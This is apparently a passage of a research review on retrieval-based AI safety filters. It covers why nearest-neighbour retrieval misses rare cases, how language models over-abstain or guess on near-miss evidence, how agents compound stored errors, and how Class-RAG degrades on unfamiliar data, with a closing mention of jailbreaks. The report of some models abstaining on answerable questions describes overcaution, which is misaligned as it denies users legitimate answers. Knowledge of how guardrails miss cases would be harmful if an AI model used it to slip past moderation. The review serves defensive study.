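Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tested a system that does have a library. An ordinary language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. A nearest-neighbour language model also searches a store in which each entry pairs the model's internal representation of a passage with the token that came next. The k nearest entries vote by the formula given earlier, and the system mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

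final probability = 0.25 × library's probability + 0.75 × model's own probability

The library improves the prediction of a token only when it gives that token a higher probability than the model does. The method's inventors suggested that explicit memory would be especially useful for rare cases.

Nishida and colleagues paired GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a library of about 117 million tokens from Wikipedia. GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, so the library added much text that the model had not been trained on. They re-split the text so that the test passages contained many rare tokens. On these passages, the library reduced perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, from 17.30 to 15.68 (lower is better). The reduction was larger on the standard test passages, which have fewer rare tokens, from 14.37 to 10.74.

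Those averages hide a loss on the tail. For tokens that occurred less than about 100,000 times in the library, the library gave the correct token a lower average probability than the model did, and the shortfall was largest below 1,000 occurrences. The gains came from common tokens. Four examples show the pattern:

| Correct token | Copies in library | Searches that returned a copy | Library's probability | Model's own probability |
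|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 60% | 13.7% | 51.8% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 52% | 2.9% | 32.0% |
| recommendation | 966 | 57% | 1.6% | 30.9% |
| song | 67,141 | 99% | 52.5% | 42.1% |

For "FreeBSD", consulting the library lowers the average probability of the correct token from 32% to about 25%. The result for "recommendation" is more surprising, since the library held nearly a thousand copies of the word and still did badly. A hundred thousand occurrences in 117 million tokens is about one in 1,200, so "rare" in this test includes some fairly ordinary words.

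The model in this comparison already knew these words. A library might help more with something the model has never seen, such as a scam that first appeared last week, because the model's own prediction would be nearly useless. The test did not isolate such cases. But Nishida and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted tokens by their frequency in a replica of GPT-2's training data, so the library did not make up for the model's weakness on tokens the model had rarely seen.

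### Why the search missed

The most direct cause was that the search often failed to return the rare token, so the library gave it a probability of zero. With 16 neighbours, the search missed more than half the time for tokens with fewer than 10,000 copies, while with 1,024 neighbours it missed that often only for tokens with fewer than ten copies.

A wider search has a drawback, because it also brings in more competing entries. Suppose one exemplar has the right verdict and m others, all further away by the same distance g, have the wrong one. With the exponential weights, the lone exemplar wins only if exp(g/τ) > m, which means

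g > τ × ln m

With τ = 0.1, the rare exemplar must be closer than its rivals by 0.26 to outweigh 14 of them combined, and by 0.69 to outweigh 1,023. Retrieving more exemplars therefore makes the search more likely to find the rare one, but makes that exemplar less likely to determine the verdict. Nishida and colleagues tried various numbers of neighbours and values of τ, and none removed the shortfall.

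The second cause was that entries for rare tokens were more scattered, with entries for other tokens among them. For one passage that should have continued with "FreeBSD", the three nearest entries predicted "the", "Perl" and "a". For tokens with fewer than ten copies, an entry's nearest neighbour usually belonged to a different token, partly because a token stored once has no other copy to be near.

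The third cause was compression. To save space, the library stored each list of 1,600 numbers as 64 short codes, which distorted the entries for rare tokens more than those for common ones. But the correlation between a token's distortion and the library's benefit was only −0.20, and a safety library of a few thousand exemplars can do without compression. The first two problems are harder to avoid because they come from the embedding.

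### Rare names and keyword search

Research on question answering shows the same weakness in retrieval alone. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) compared DPR, a dense retriever (one that searches by comparing embeddings), with BM25, a standard keyword search. The test used simple questions about 24 types of fact, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", whose answers were in Wikipedia. DPR put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 49.7% of the questions, compared with 72.0% for BM25. On a widely used set of ordinary questions, DPR led by 80.1% to 64.4%. DPR did well on the most common names and much worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to rarity. Since the passages were in the collection, these failures are retrieval misses, not coverage gaps.

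Training DPR on birthplace questions about other people raised its accuracy on that type of question from 25.4% to 73.9%. Retraining only the part that embeds stored passages raised it to 72.8%, but retraining only the part that embeds questions raised it to just 45.4%. The original model had embedded the birthplace passages close together, which made it hard to match a question to the right one. Retraining also lowered accuracy on the ordinary questions from 80.1% to 62.8%. A safety operator could retrain an embedding in the same way, but only for a type of miss that somebody has noticed.

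Newer retrievers have caught up with keyword search on average. Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* that three recent models score between 70.8% and 72.4% on the same questions, against 71.2% for BM25. They also built a retriever that looks up each name in a separate table of embeddings, which an operator can extend without retraining. Adding this lookup raised a basic retriever from 56.8% to 69.4% and one of the recent models from 71.0% to 76.8%, and it helped most with rare names. A simpler remedy is to combine dense retrieval with keyword search. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) reports 56.6% for a dense retriever, 70.8% for BM25 and 73.3% for both together.

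Rare names are easy for keyword search to match because the same name appears in the question and the passage. But the nurse's plainly worded question may share hardly any words with a stored example about opioid titration.

A retriever may also miss a rare precedent because it is biased towards expected answers. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrievers pairs of one-sentence passages that differed only in the answer they contained. The more strongly a retriever's underlying language model expected one answer, the more the retriever tended to favour the passage containing it, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. A weaker tendency remained when the passage with the expected answer did not address the question. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a recent model, had one of the two highest correlations, so better embeddings may not remove the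 problem. If moderation filters share this bias, a search on the nurse's question might favour exemplars that fit the usual reason for asking about dangerous doses. The study covered only factual questions, and only cases where the model already leaned towards the standard answer.

### Is the embedding too small?

One might suspect that a list of a few thousand numbers has too little room to keep all the rare cases apart. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit of this kind. Suppose a library has n exemplars and, for every possible set of k of them, some query must rank that set above all the others by a margin of 2γ. Each set then needs its own query, and these queries must lie at least 2γ apart. Only so many points with that spacing fit on a sphere in d dimensions, which gives

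d ≥ ln(number of possible sets of k exemplars) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

For a million exemplars and γ = 0.1, the bound is six dimensions for a single exemplar, 12 for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096 dimensions, and most embeddings in large search engines have under 1,000. A shortage of dimensions is therefore a poor explanation for a search that misses one rare precedent. It matters more when a decision needs several exemplars that have little in common, such as one about clinical dosing and one about fictional poisonings.

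Weller and colleagues also built a simple test of such combinations. It has 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct people. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct people into their top 100, while BM25 was nearly perfect. In a version with only 46 descriptions, the embedding models still could not reliably find both people within their top 20, although 12 dimensions are enough in principle. The number of dimensions alone does not explain that failure, so the way the models place texts must also contribute to it.

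Keyword search did not solve the problem either, because BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89% when synonyms replaced the original words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 descriptions at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. A guardrail with a few dozen stored incidents could also read them all at once and avoid retrieval misses.

*Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) proves that when an embedding has too few dimensions relative to the data's true number, its judgements about which of two items is closer to a third are, in the worst case, no better than chance. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes stored documents, particularly outliers, that can never be the nearest neighbour of any query. This can happen when a system ranks by raw dot products, because longer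 vectors can outscore a shorter one for every query. Comparing only angles prevents this, because a document always ranks first for a query pointing in the same direction.

### Where retrieval did help the tail

Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, got a more favourable result with the same type of nearest-neighbour model. They tested it on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often it gave the grammatical one the higher probability. With GPT-2 XL, adding the library raised accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 71% to 83% for sentences with rare words, while accuracy for common words fell from 96% to 95%. On relative clauses, accuracy rose from 41% to 70% for rare words and from 89% to 95% for common ones. The gap between rare and common words narrowed in every test but never closed. Liu and Kim chose their main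 settings partly because these helped with rare words, so the true gains may be somewhat smaller.

In the first study, the search had to find the rare token itself, whereas in the second the words were rare but the grammatical pattern was common, so entries with quite different words could help. Liu and Kim found that the retrieved entries needed to share the sentence's structure to help. Retrieving by meaning alone mostly did not help or did harm, and for rare words, similar entries without the right structure never beat randomly chosen entries that had it.

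The equivalent in moderation would be a familiar kind of request about an obscure drug. Stored examples about other drugs could be enough to decide it, if the embedding reflects the features that determine the verdict. It is harder to decide a request that is unusual because of who is asking or why. The nurse's request, for example, uses common words, but the verdict depends on her role.

GE HealthCare's *Dynamic Uncertainty Ranking* takes candidate examples from a search such as BM25, then learns to rank highly those that lead a language model to correct answers. The company reports gains of up to 5.96% over other retrieval methods on hard, long-tail questions. That figure does not show how much retrieval itself helps, and reranking cannot recover an example that the first search missed.

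### How the theory and the test fit together

Feldman's theorem and the results of Nishida and colleagues do not conflict. The theorem shows what a learner loses by getting singletons wrong if its answer for a stored example carries over to other cases of the same kind. In the language model's library, the answer often failed to carry over because the embedding had placed those other cases elsewhere. This coupling was weak for the rare items, and the theorem relies on it most for those items.

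As a rough example, suppose the filter for which kinds stored once make up 8% of traffic would decide half of those cases wrongly without the exemplars. If every later case reaches its exemplar and follows it, the exemplars prevent errors on 4% of all traffic. If only one in ten does, they prevent errors on 0.4%. The library is the same in both situations, so counting the kinds it contains would not reveal the difference.

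Predicting tokens is only an analogy for making safety decisions. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a neighbour of a different kind almost always points to the wrong one. A filter usually has only two verdicts, so such a neighbour may still have the right one. For example, a stored question from a pharmacist about insulin could lead the filter to the correct verdict on the nurse's question. But GPT-2's own prediction kept three-quarters of the weight when the library failed, whereas a filter that relies on a plain vote has no other prediction to use.

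None of these retrieval studies measured moderation verdicts, so an operator who wants to know how strong the coupling is has to test it. The operator could take a sample of singletons and ask people who have not seen the stored wording to write new cases that deserve the same verdicts for the same reasons. The test would count how often the mechanism retrieves the matching exemplar and how often it follows that exemplar. Exact copies would not be useful test cases because they lie at distance zero from the stored exemplars.

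## What happens when the retrieved examples do not fit?

When the library has no suitable example, or the search misses it, the decision component must still decide based on the k nearest cases. Whether an error goes unnoticed depends largely on whether the component can detect that those cases do not fit.

### Why a vote hides the distance

A weighted vote cannot detect that the retrieved examples do not fit. As the earlier comparison of a familiar and a rare request showed, the vote does not change when the same amount is added to every distance.

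With two exemplars, the voting formula reduces to

share of the nearer exemplar = 1 / [1 + exp(−gap/τ)]

The relative weight of the two examples depends only on the gap between their distances. With τ = 0.1, a "block" at distance 0.2 outweighs an "allow" at 0.4 by 88% to 12%, and a "block" at 1.2 outweighs an "allow" at 1.4 by the same margin, even though the second request is much further from anything in the library. If distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, as is common, a distance above 1 means the angle is more than 90 degrees. An operator who reads the 88% as the filter's confidence would trust both verdicts equally.

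Weights based on similarity have the same weakness. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that decides how to use its memory by averaging the results of past attempts, giving more weight to recent attempts and to attempts at similar tasks. Halving every similarity leaves that average unchanged. A similarity threshold avoids the problem by checking how similar each past task is.

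### Can a language model detect a poor fit?

Class-RAG and the agent guardrail of Choi and colleagues give the retrieved examples to a language model, which could conclude that none of them applies. The best evidence on how well models do this comes from question answering, where a model reads retrieved passages and should decline to answer if they don't contain enough information.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates two possible reasons for a wrong answer: the passages lacked the necessary information, or the model misused it. The paper calls a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to name Ali's country, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so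 a system can apply it to live questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

A language model labeled the cases at scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A smaller model, FLAMe, agreed on 88%. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched the human labels on 81%, but that method requires knowing the answer.

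They then tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B on 452 questions about changing facts and 1,000 questions from two collections that often require combining several facts. These are now old models. Retrieval improved overall performance, but it also made the larger models abstain less:

| Model | Abstention without retrieval | Abstention with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
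| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this drop is desirable, since a model should answer when retrieval supplies what it needs. But when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that needed several facts, although Claude abstained more than the others. Joren and colleagues suggest that having some context, even if it is insufficient, may make a model more confident.

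The leading models still answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context correctly. Sometimes they could answer without the context or fill in a missing fact. On yes-or-no questions, they also had an even chance of guessing correctly. A filter with two verdicts will likewise get some decisions right by luck when its exemplars are irrelevant, so its average error rate will understate how often the exemplars fail to fit.

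A rule that abstains whenever the context is insufficient would discard all those correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals, the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was correct and FLAMe's yes-or-no label for whether the context was sufficient. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, used both to predict the risk that the answer was wrong, and the system abstained when that risk exceeded a cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes the answer rate, which is the share of cases on which the system gives a decision.

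Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on one collection by over 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70% of questions, and by over 10% for Gemma at the strictest settings. On another collection, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, the label did not improve accuracy. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, because the retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

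A safety filter could use a similar rater to check whether the retrieved exemplars settle the new case. This would be harder than checking whether a passage contains a birthplace, which is fairly clear. The rater would have to judge, for example, whether a verdict about a pharmacist's insulin question extends to a nurse's morphine question.

### Evidence that is close but too general

Joren and colleagues put all insufficient context in one category. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, studied a type that resembles a near miss. One of their questions is which disease the drug lovastatin treats, and the correct answer is familial hyperlipidemia. A page that mentions only "hyperlipidemia", the broader family of diseases, is accurate and relevant but does not settle the question. The researchers compared these family-only pages with silent pages, which discuss the drug but mention neither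 the disease nor its family.

The researchers wrote 856 multiple-choice questions, each with five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". The main analysis tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the 481 questions whose wrong options were all closely related to the right one. Because some questions were harder than others, the researchers compared each model's answer after reading the page with its answer to the same question without any page.

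A silent page raised the abstention rate by 28.5 percentage points, while a family-only page raised it by 14.7, a difference of 13.8 points (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 20.3). Compared with the silent page, the family-only page raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.7 points and the rate of correct answers by 6.1. The difference in abstention was large for OLMo 2 and Granite 3.1 but only 1.1 points for Qwen2.5.

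A second test gives stronger evidence that the family name caused the change. Rayeed and colleagues took 130 pages that named the correct disease and made two edited versions of each. One replaced the disease's name with its family's name, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The questions stayed the same. The models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often with the family name than with the deletion, and this time all three showed the effect. Qwen2.5, for instance, abstained on 70.0% of questions after the deletion and 43.8% after the replacement.

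The effect tended to be stronger for smaller families. Family-only pages lowered abstention by 17 to 18 points when the family had up to 20 members. For larger families, the drop was only 6.5 points and was not statistically significant. So the models were most likely to guess when the evidence came closest to settling the question. The main results also held on 900 questions about which species eat, infest or pollinate each other, where most of the extra answers were wrong.

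Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, provide evidence from larger models. They gave four open-weight models of 30 to 120 billion parameters a total of 709 difficult research questions, along with different kinds of text. Neutral text came from other documents, probably on the same topic. Partial text included excerpts from relevant documents that did not contain the answer. The table compares abstention in the two studies:

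| Model | Study | Uninformative text | Close but insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rayeed and colleagues | 83.8% | 55.3% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | Rayeed and colleagues | 75.0% | 43.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Rayeed and colleagues | 45.0% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Pagadala and colleagues | 57.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Pagadala and colleagues | 41.8% | 27.9% |
| gpt-oss 120B | Pagadala and colleagues | 31.9% | 21.2% |
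| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | Pagadala and colleagues | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Models abstained less with close text in every row, but the raw figures exaggerate the effect for Qwen2.5, which abstained less on the family-only questions even before it read a page. The larger models' figures also come from an unusual setting, because Pagadala and colleagues chose questions that each model had first answered wrongly and, in three of the four conditions, put that wrong answer back into the conversation. The partial text did help somewhat, because models that answered were less likely to repeat their earlier mistake.

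### Does an instruction to abstain help?

Rayeed and colleagues added a line telling the models to choose "Not enough information to tell" when a page named only a broad category. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on these family-only pages, but it rose nearly as much on silent pages, and by 9.1 points on pages that contained the answer. The models became more cautious in general but did not learn to recognise near misses. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, also gave many more wrong answers on family-only pages than on silent ones.

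The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. On family-only pages, the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave their wrong choices an average probability between 0.77 and 0.99. A confidence cut-off low enough to keep the correct answers would have kept most of the wrong ones.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a pilot study, reports a much better result from an instruction. Each of its 30 cases had a three-part question and reference material that usually covered only some of the parts. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and point out any gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

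Model size does not explain the conflict, since Llama 3.1 8B is about as large as the models in the other study. The type of gap is a more likely explanation. The uncovered parts in Mohammadi's study mostly needed a separate fact that the material lacked, whereas a family-only page contains something that looks like an answer. Mohammadi cites a 2026 study by Setiawan in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when evidence was misleading.

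Even with the instruction, Mohammadi's models sometimes overstated the material, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "No". A stronger model that judged the same answers found an unsupported addition in 17% to 19% of the covered parts. A filter could make a similar mistake. If a question in a stored example was allowed because the user was a pharmacist, the filter might allow that question from anyone.

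### What recent models detect and miss

A satellite-data benchmark suggests that many newer models are good at recognising when they have too little evidence. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 12 recent models four decades of raw satellite records for 56 sites and asked them 238 questions, such as whether a forest had become less green. The models worked as agents that could write code and view images, and could always answer "insufficient evidence".

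Abstaining was the right answer to 12 of the questions because clouds or gaps left too few clear observations. Each model attempted these questions three times, making 36 attempts in total. Ten of the models abstained in at least 30 attempts, including GPT-6 Astra in all 36 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35. Kimi K2.5 abstained in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in five.

Some models abstained too readily. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra abstained in 30% to 43% of attempts at questions about what was on the ground, such as whether a fire had burned an area. They usually did so without looking at an image. Many of these questions were answerable. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of them in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

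These results do not necessarily contradict the studies of near misses, because the evidence in the 12 questions was sparse, not misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested misleading evidence separately. For 22 other questions, they altered one satellite's data, usually by changing its readings from 2018 onward by up to 20%. Nothing had changed on the ground, and the agents could have detected each alteration by checking data from another satellite that observed the same place.

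Models had consistently answered the original question correctly in 200 cases, and 53.5% of those answers became wrong after the alteration. Removing 5% of the clear images at random, as a control, changed only 12% of answers. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which scored highest overall, lost seven of its 21 correct answers. The agents sometimes saw the discrepancy but misread it. In one attempt, GPT-6 Sol noted that a second satellite did not show the decline, then still reported a decline. The agents blamed the instrument in only 3.5% of the wrong attempts.

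This benchmark resembles a safety filter less than the text studies do, because its agents analysed measurements instead of retrieving similar cases. But it shows that a model can abstain reliably when evidence is scarce and still fail when evidence is plentiful but misleading. The hospice nurse's case is more like the second situation, because the nurse's question about morphine retrieves many overdose questions labelled "block".

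### When the mechanism stores its own mistakes

In the studies so far, a misleading passage affects one answer. A guardrail that adds its own decisions to its library can also pass an error on to later cases. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three agents. One wrote code to query health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model.

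The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more the agent's output resembled their stored outputs. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct solutions. But the researchers also tested a version of the driving agent with each stored output replaced by the correct one. It did better from the start than the agent that learned from its own outputs, and when the agent stored everything, the difference grew over time. This shows that errors in the stored outputs were affecting later decisions.

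One paper compared four policies for adding to memory. The strict policy stored only outputs that were close enough to the known correct answer, while the coarse policy used a language model to judge them.

| Agent | Fixed initial memory | Store everything | Coarse check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
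| Network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Storing everything gave worse results than adding nothing for two of the agents and almost the same results for the third. The strict check worked best for all three, but a live guardrail could rarely use it because the actions it wrongly allows often go unreported.

Xiong and colleagues also found that some memories were poor guides even though they resembled the new task. They deleted any memory that had led to bad results on average after a minimum number of uses. Combined with the strict check, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When they used the coarse judge to identify bad results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The method is also unlikely to remove an exemplar with a wrong verdict on a rare kind of request, because the search may never retrieve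 it often enough to reach the minimum number of uses.

A stored mistake can also defeat a distance check. Suppose the filter wrongly allows a new kind of harmful request whose nearest exemplar is at distance 1.2. The large distance could still alert someone. But if the filter stores that request with the verdict "allow", the next request of that kind may be at distance 0.1 from its nearest exemplar. The distance would then no longer warn of a poor fit, and the wrong verdict would seem to have a close precedent. This scenario is an inference from how the search works, not a result from the agent study.

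Some systems store general lessons instead of whole cases. For example, Choi and colleagues' guardrail stores conditions for blocking and permitting requests. Wang and colleagues compared these approaches in agents that carried out household tasks, shopped online and did simple science experiments in simulations. They used three language models and let each agent update its memory over ten rounds of 50 tasks.

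Agents that stored records of what they had done succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks on average. Agents that stored rules and summaries drawn from those records succeeded on 49.0%, and agents that stored both on 49.3%. The best design, at 59.9%, kept the records, wrote fresh guidance for a task when it seemed useful, and discarded it afterwards. In a direct comparison on two types of task with two of the models, discarding the guidance beat storing it every time, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. All these designs beat the paper's standard agent, which had no stored experience and averaged about 41%.

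Wang and colleagues propose that a bad rule can return after it is deleted, because the agent records actions that the rule influenced, and a later summary of those records produces the rule again. Rules did tend to be associated with failure when their predecessors were. But hard tasks could produce the same result, so the pattern does not show that one bad rule caused the next.

Another test measured the immediate effect of wrong rules on 30 tasks. The agent succeeded on 23% of them without rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with wrong ones. The difference between 23% and 20% is a single task, so the test provides little evidence of how much harm wrong rules do, though it does suggest that useful rules help.

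These results suggest that a guardrail should keep the original case alongside any rule derived from it. If the library holds only the rule "block requests for lethal doses", the model has no record that the original request came from someone planning to poison a relative. Given the full case, it might distinguish the nurse's request from that one.

### When a near miss is worse than an empty result

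A near miss can produce more correct decisions as well as more wrong ones, so whether it is worse than finding nothing depends on what each outcome costs. Let b be the benefit of a correct answer compared with abstaining, and c the cost of a wrong answer compared with abstaining. In the drug questions, family-only pages produced 6.1 points more correct answers and 7.7 points more wrong ones than silent pages did. The near miss was therefore worse if

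7.7 × c > 6.1 × b

which means that c is more than about 0.8 times b. In the species questions, with 2.7 points more correct answers and 11.6 points more wrong ones, it was worse if c was more than about 0.23 times b. These thresholds are rough, because neither gain in correct answers was statistically significant. But in safety work, wrongly allowing something dangerous will often cost far more than sending the case to a reviewer, so the condition would usually hold.

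That calculation assumes that the system abstains when it retrieves nothing. If it instead allows anything it can't match, as hash matching does, a near miss may be safer than no match. A loosely related "block" exemplar might stop a new kind of harmful request that would otherwise pass, even if the reason for stopping it is poor. A near miss is most dangerous when an empty result would have sent the case to a person, and when the retrieved exemplar shares the case's topic but not the fact that determines the verdict. The nurse's question meets the second condition, because the overdose exemplars match its subject but differ in who is asking and why.

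None of these studies tested an allow-or-block filter on near misses, so applying their results to such filters is an inference. Filters may be safer when the model reads two exemplars with opposite verdicts, since the conflict is a warning that a single family-only page does not provide. But they may also be less safe, because each exemplar comes with a verdict that the model can copy.

Pagadala and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how strong that pull could be. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained neutral text and no earlier answer. When the conversation contained a confident wrong answer, Gemma repeated it on 160 of those questions. That answer was Gemma's own and concerned the same question, so a verdict on a different case may have less influence. The developers of Class-RAG tested more directly how verdicts influence moderation, by flipping the labels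 on the retrieved examples.

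## How do example-based safety systems perform on unfamiliar cases?

Class-RAG, which Chen and colleagues built at Meta in 2024, is the best-documented filter of this type. For each new prompt, it retrieves two safe and two unsafe examples, each with a short explanation of its label written by a larger Llama model. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on prompts that came with such examples, then uses them to estimate the probability that the new prompt is unsafe.

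The library came from CoPro, a dataset of unsafe prompts for image generators and safe rewrites of them. CoPro's training set has 61,128 prompts, each linked to a concept. For each concept, Chen and colleagues sorted the safe prompts into seven clusters and kept the prompt at the centre of each, then did the same for the unsafe prompts. This left 7,050 exemplars, 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe.

To test how closely the filter follows its exemplars, Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the library, removed the explanations, and ran the filter on CoPro's test prompts. The verdict changed from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. The wrong labels thus made the filter block harmless prompts far more often than they made it allow harmful ones, a difference the researchers attribute to Llama 3's safety training.

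That is reassuring about harmful prompts, but less so about harmless ones like the hospice nurse's question. An operator who learns that the filter refused her question might store it with the verdict "allow", but the filter may give that exemplar less weight than the "block" exemplars around it. Chen and colleagues list the filter's handling of safe exemplars as a weakness to fix. The test used prompts from the same dataset as the library, so it does not show how strongly exemplars steer the filter on unfamiliar prompts.

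### A library from the wrong source

Chen and colleagues scored their filters by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the filter flags. Lowering the probability threshold for flagging a prompt raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so a filter that ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one scores 1. A random ranking scores about the share of test prompts that are unsafe.

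Class-RAG scored 1.000 on CoPro's test prompts. It also scored 1.000 on a second CoPro test set labelled "out-of-distribution", as did a version of Llama 3 that the team had fine-tuned on CoPro without retrieval.

The team then tested the filters on I2P++, which combines unsafe image prompts (I2P) with photograph captions that they assumed were all safe. I2P supplies 4,703 of the 29,717 prompts, so about 16% are unsafe and a random ranking would score about 0.16. The table gives each filter's score and how much of the gap between 0.16 and 1 it covers. WPIE is a small classifier that Meta had trained on moderation data.

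| Filter | AUPRC on I2P++ | Distance covered from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuned without retrieval | 0.165 | 1% |
| Class-RAG, original library | 0.229 | 8% |
| WPIE | 0.361 | 24% |
| Class-RAG, no exemplars | 0.377 | 26% |
| Class-RAG, original library plus 1,691 new exemplars | 0.791 | 75% |

Class-RAG had been perfect on CoPro, but on unfamiliar data it did little better than chance with its original library. It did clearly better with no examples at all, so retrieving examples from the wrong source hurt its performance. With the original library it still beat the fine-tuned Llama 3, but comparing Class-RAG with and without examples is a fairer test of whether retrieval helps.

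The two Class-RAG results come from different experiments, but the settings match. The experiment that varied the number of exemplars includes a run with four, and its scores are identical to those for the enlarged library in the main results. The same pattern appears when Chen and colleagues average scores over the original prompts and eight versions with altered spelling or formatting. The average fell from 0.303 without exemplars to 0.235 with the original library, which lowered the score in all nine versions. The library also lowered all nine scores on UD, another set of image prompts that Chen and colleagues think is more like CoPro, though only from 0.932 to 0.914 on average. The effect is very consistent, but the nine versions are not independent tests because they share the same underlying prompts.

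One of the paper's printed examples shows poor matches for a caption. The caption described a clock tower behind a building, and its spacing had been disturbed. The system retrieved two "unsafe" prompts about old men and two "safe" ones about a dancing festival-goer and a giggling child, none of which involve buildings. One of the "unsafe" prompts describes an old man telling tales of his youth, which seems harmless, and its stored explanation appears to be an error message.

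### What new exemplars repaired

Adding exemplars helped a great deal. Chen and colleagues took 1,691 from parts of I2P++ and UD that they had set aside from testing, and the score on I2P++ rose from 0.229 to 0.791 without any retraining. They also tried smaller additions. These are the averages over the nine versions of the prompts:

| New exemplars added | Average AUPRC on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
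| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

One table in the paper gives the last average as 0.912, but its entries average about 0.68. The first 212 exemplars produced 60% of the total gain, as one would expect if a small sample already covers the common kinds of prompt. Showing the classifier eight exemplars at a time instead of two raised the average from 0.632 to 0.721.

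These results support the optimists' claim that an operator can repair a library quickly. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation (2025)*, which a TikTok engineer presented, describes a similar system already in production alongside an ordinary classifier, as a quick fix for harmful trends. But the repair in Chen and colleagues' test began with a good, correctly labeled sample of the new source, which an operator facing a new kind of misuse doesn't have until somebody notices the misuse.

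Part of the gain may also come from how I2P++ was built. Its unsafe prompts and safe captions come from different collections, so they probably differ in style as well as content. Once the library held examples of both, the classifier could have separated many of them by style alone. Style would help a live filter less, because harmful and harmless requests often come from similar users who write in similar ways.

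The method for choosing the new exemplars also worked against rare cases. Chen and colleagues sorted the safe prompts into 1,000 clusters and the unsafe ones into another 1,000, then discarded every cluster with only one member. That left 991 safe exemplars and 700 unsafe ones, so they dropped about 300 unsafe prompts that had no close match. Some of these may have been noise, but Smyth and Keane would have deleted them last, because no other exemplar can replace them. The scores do not show how the filter did on test prompts that resembled the discarded ones.

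### New attacks on familiar subjects

Several other teams have tested libraries on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. A jailbreak can be new to a library even when it contains a familiar kind of harmful request, so these tests are a narrower challenge than a change of source.

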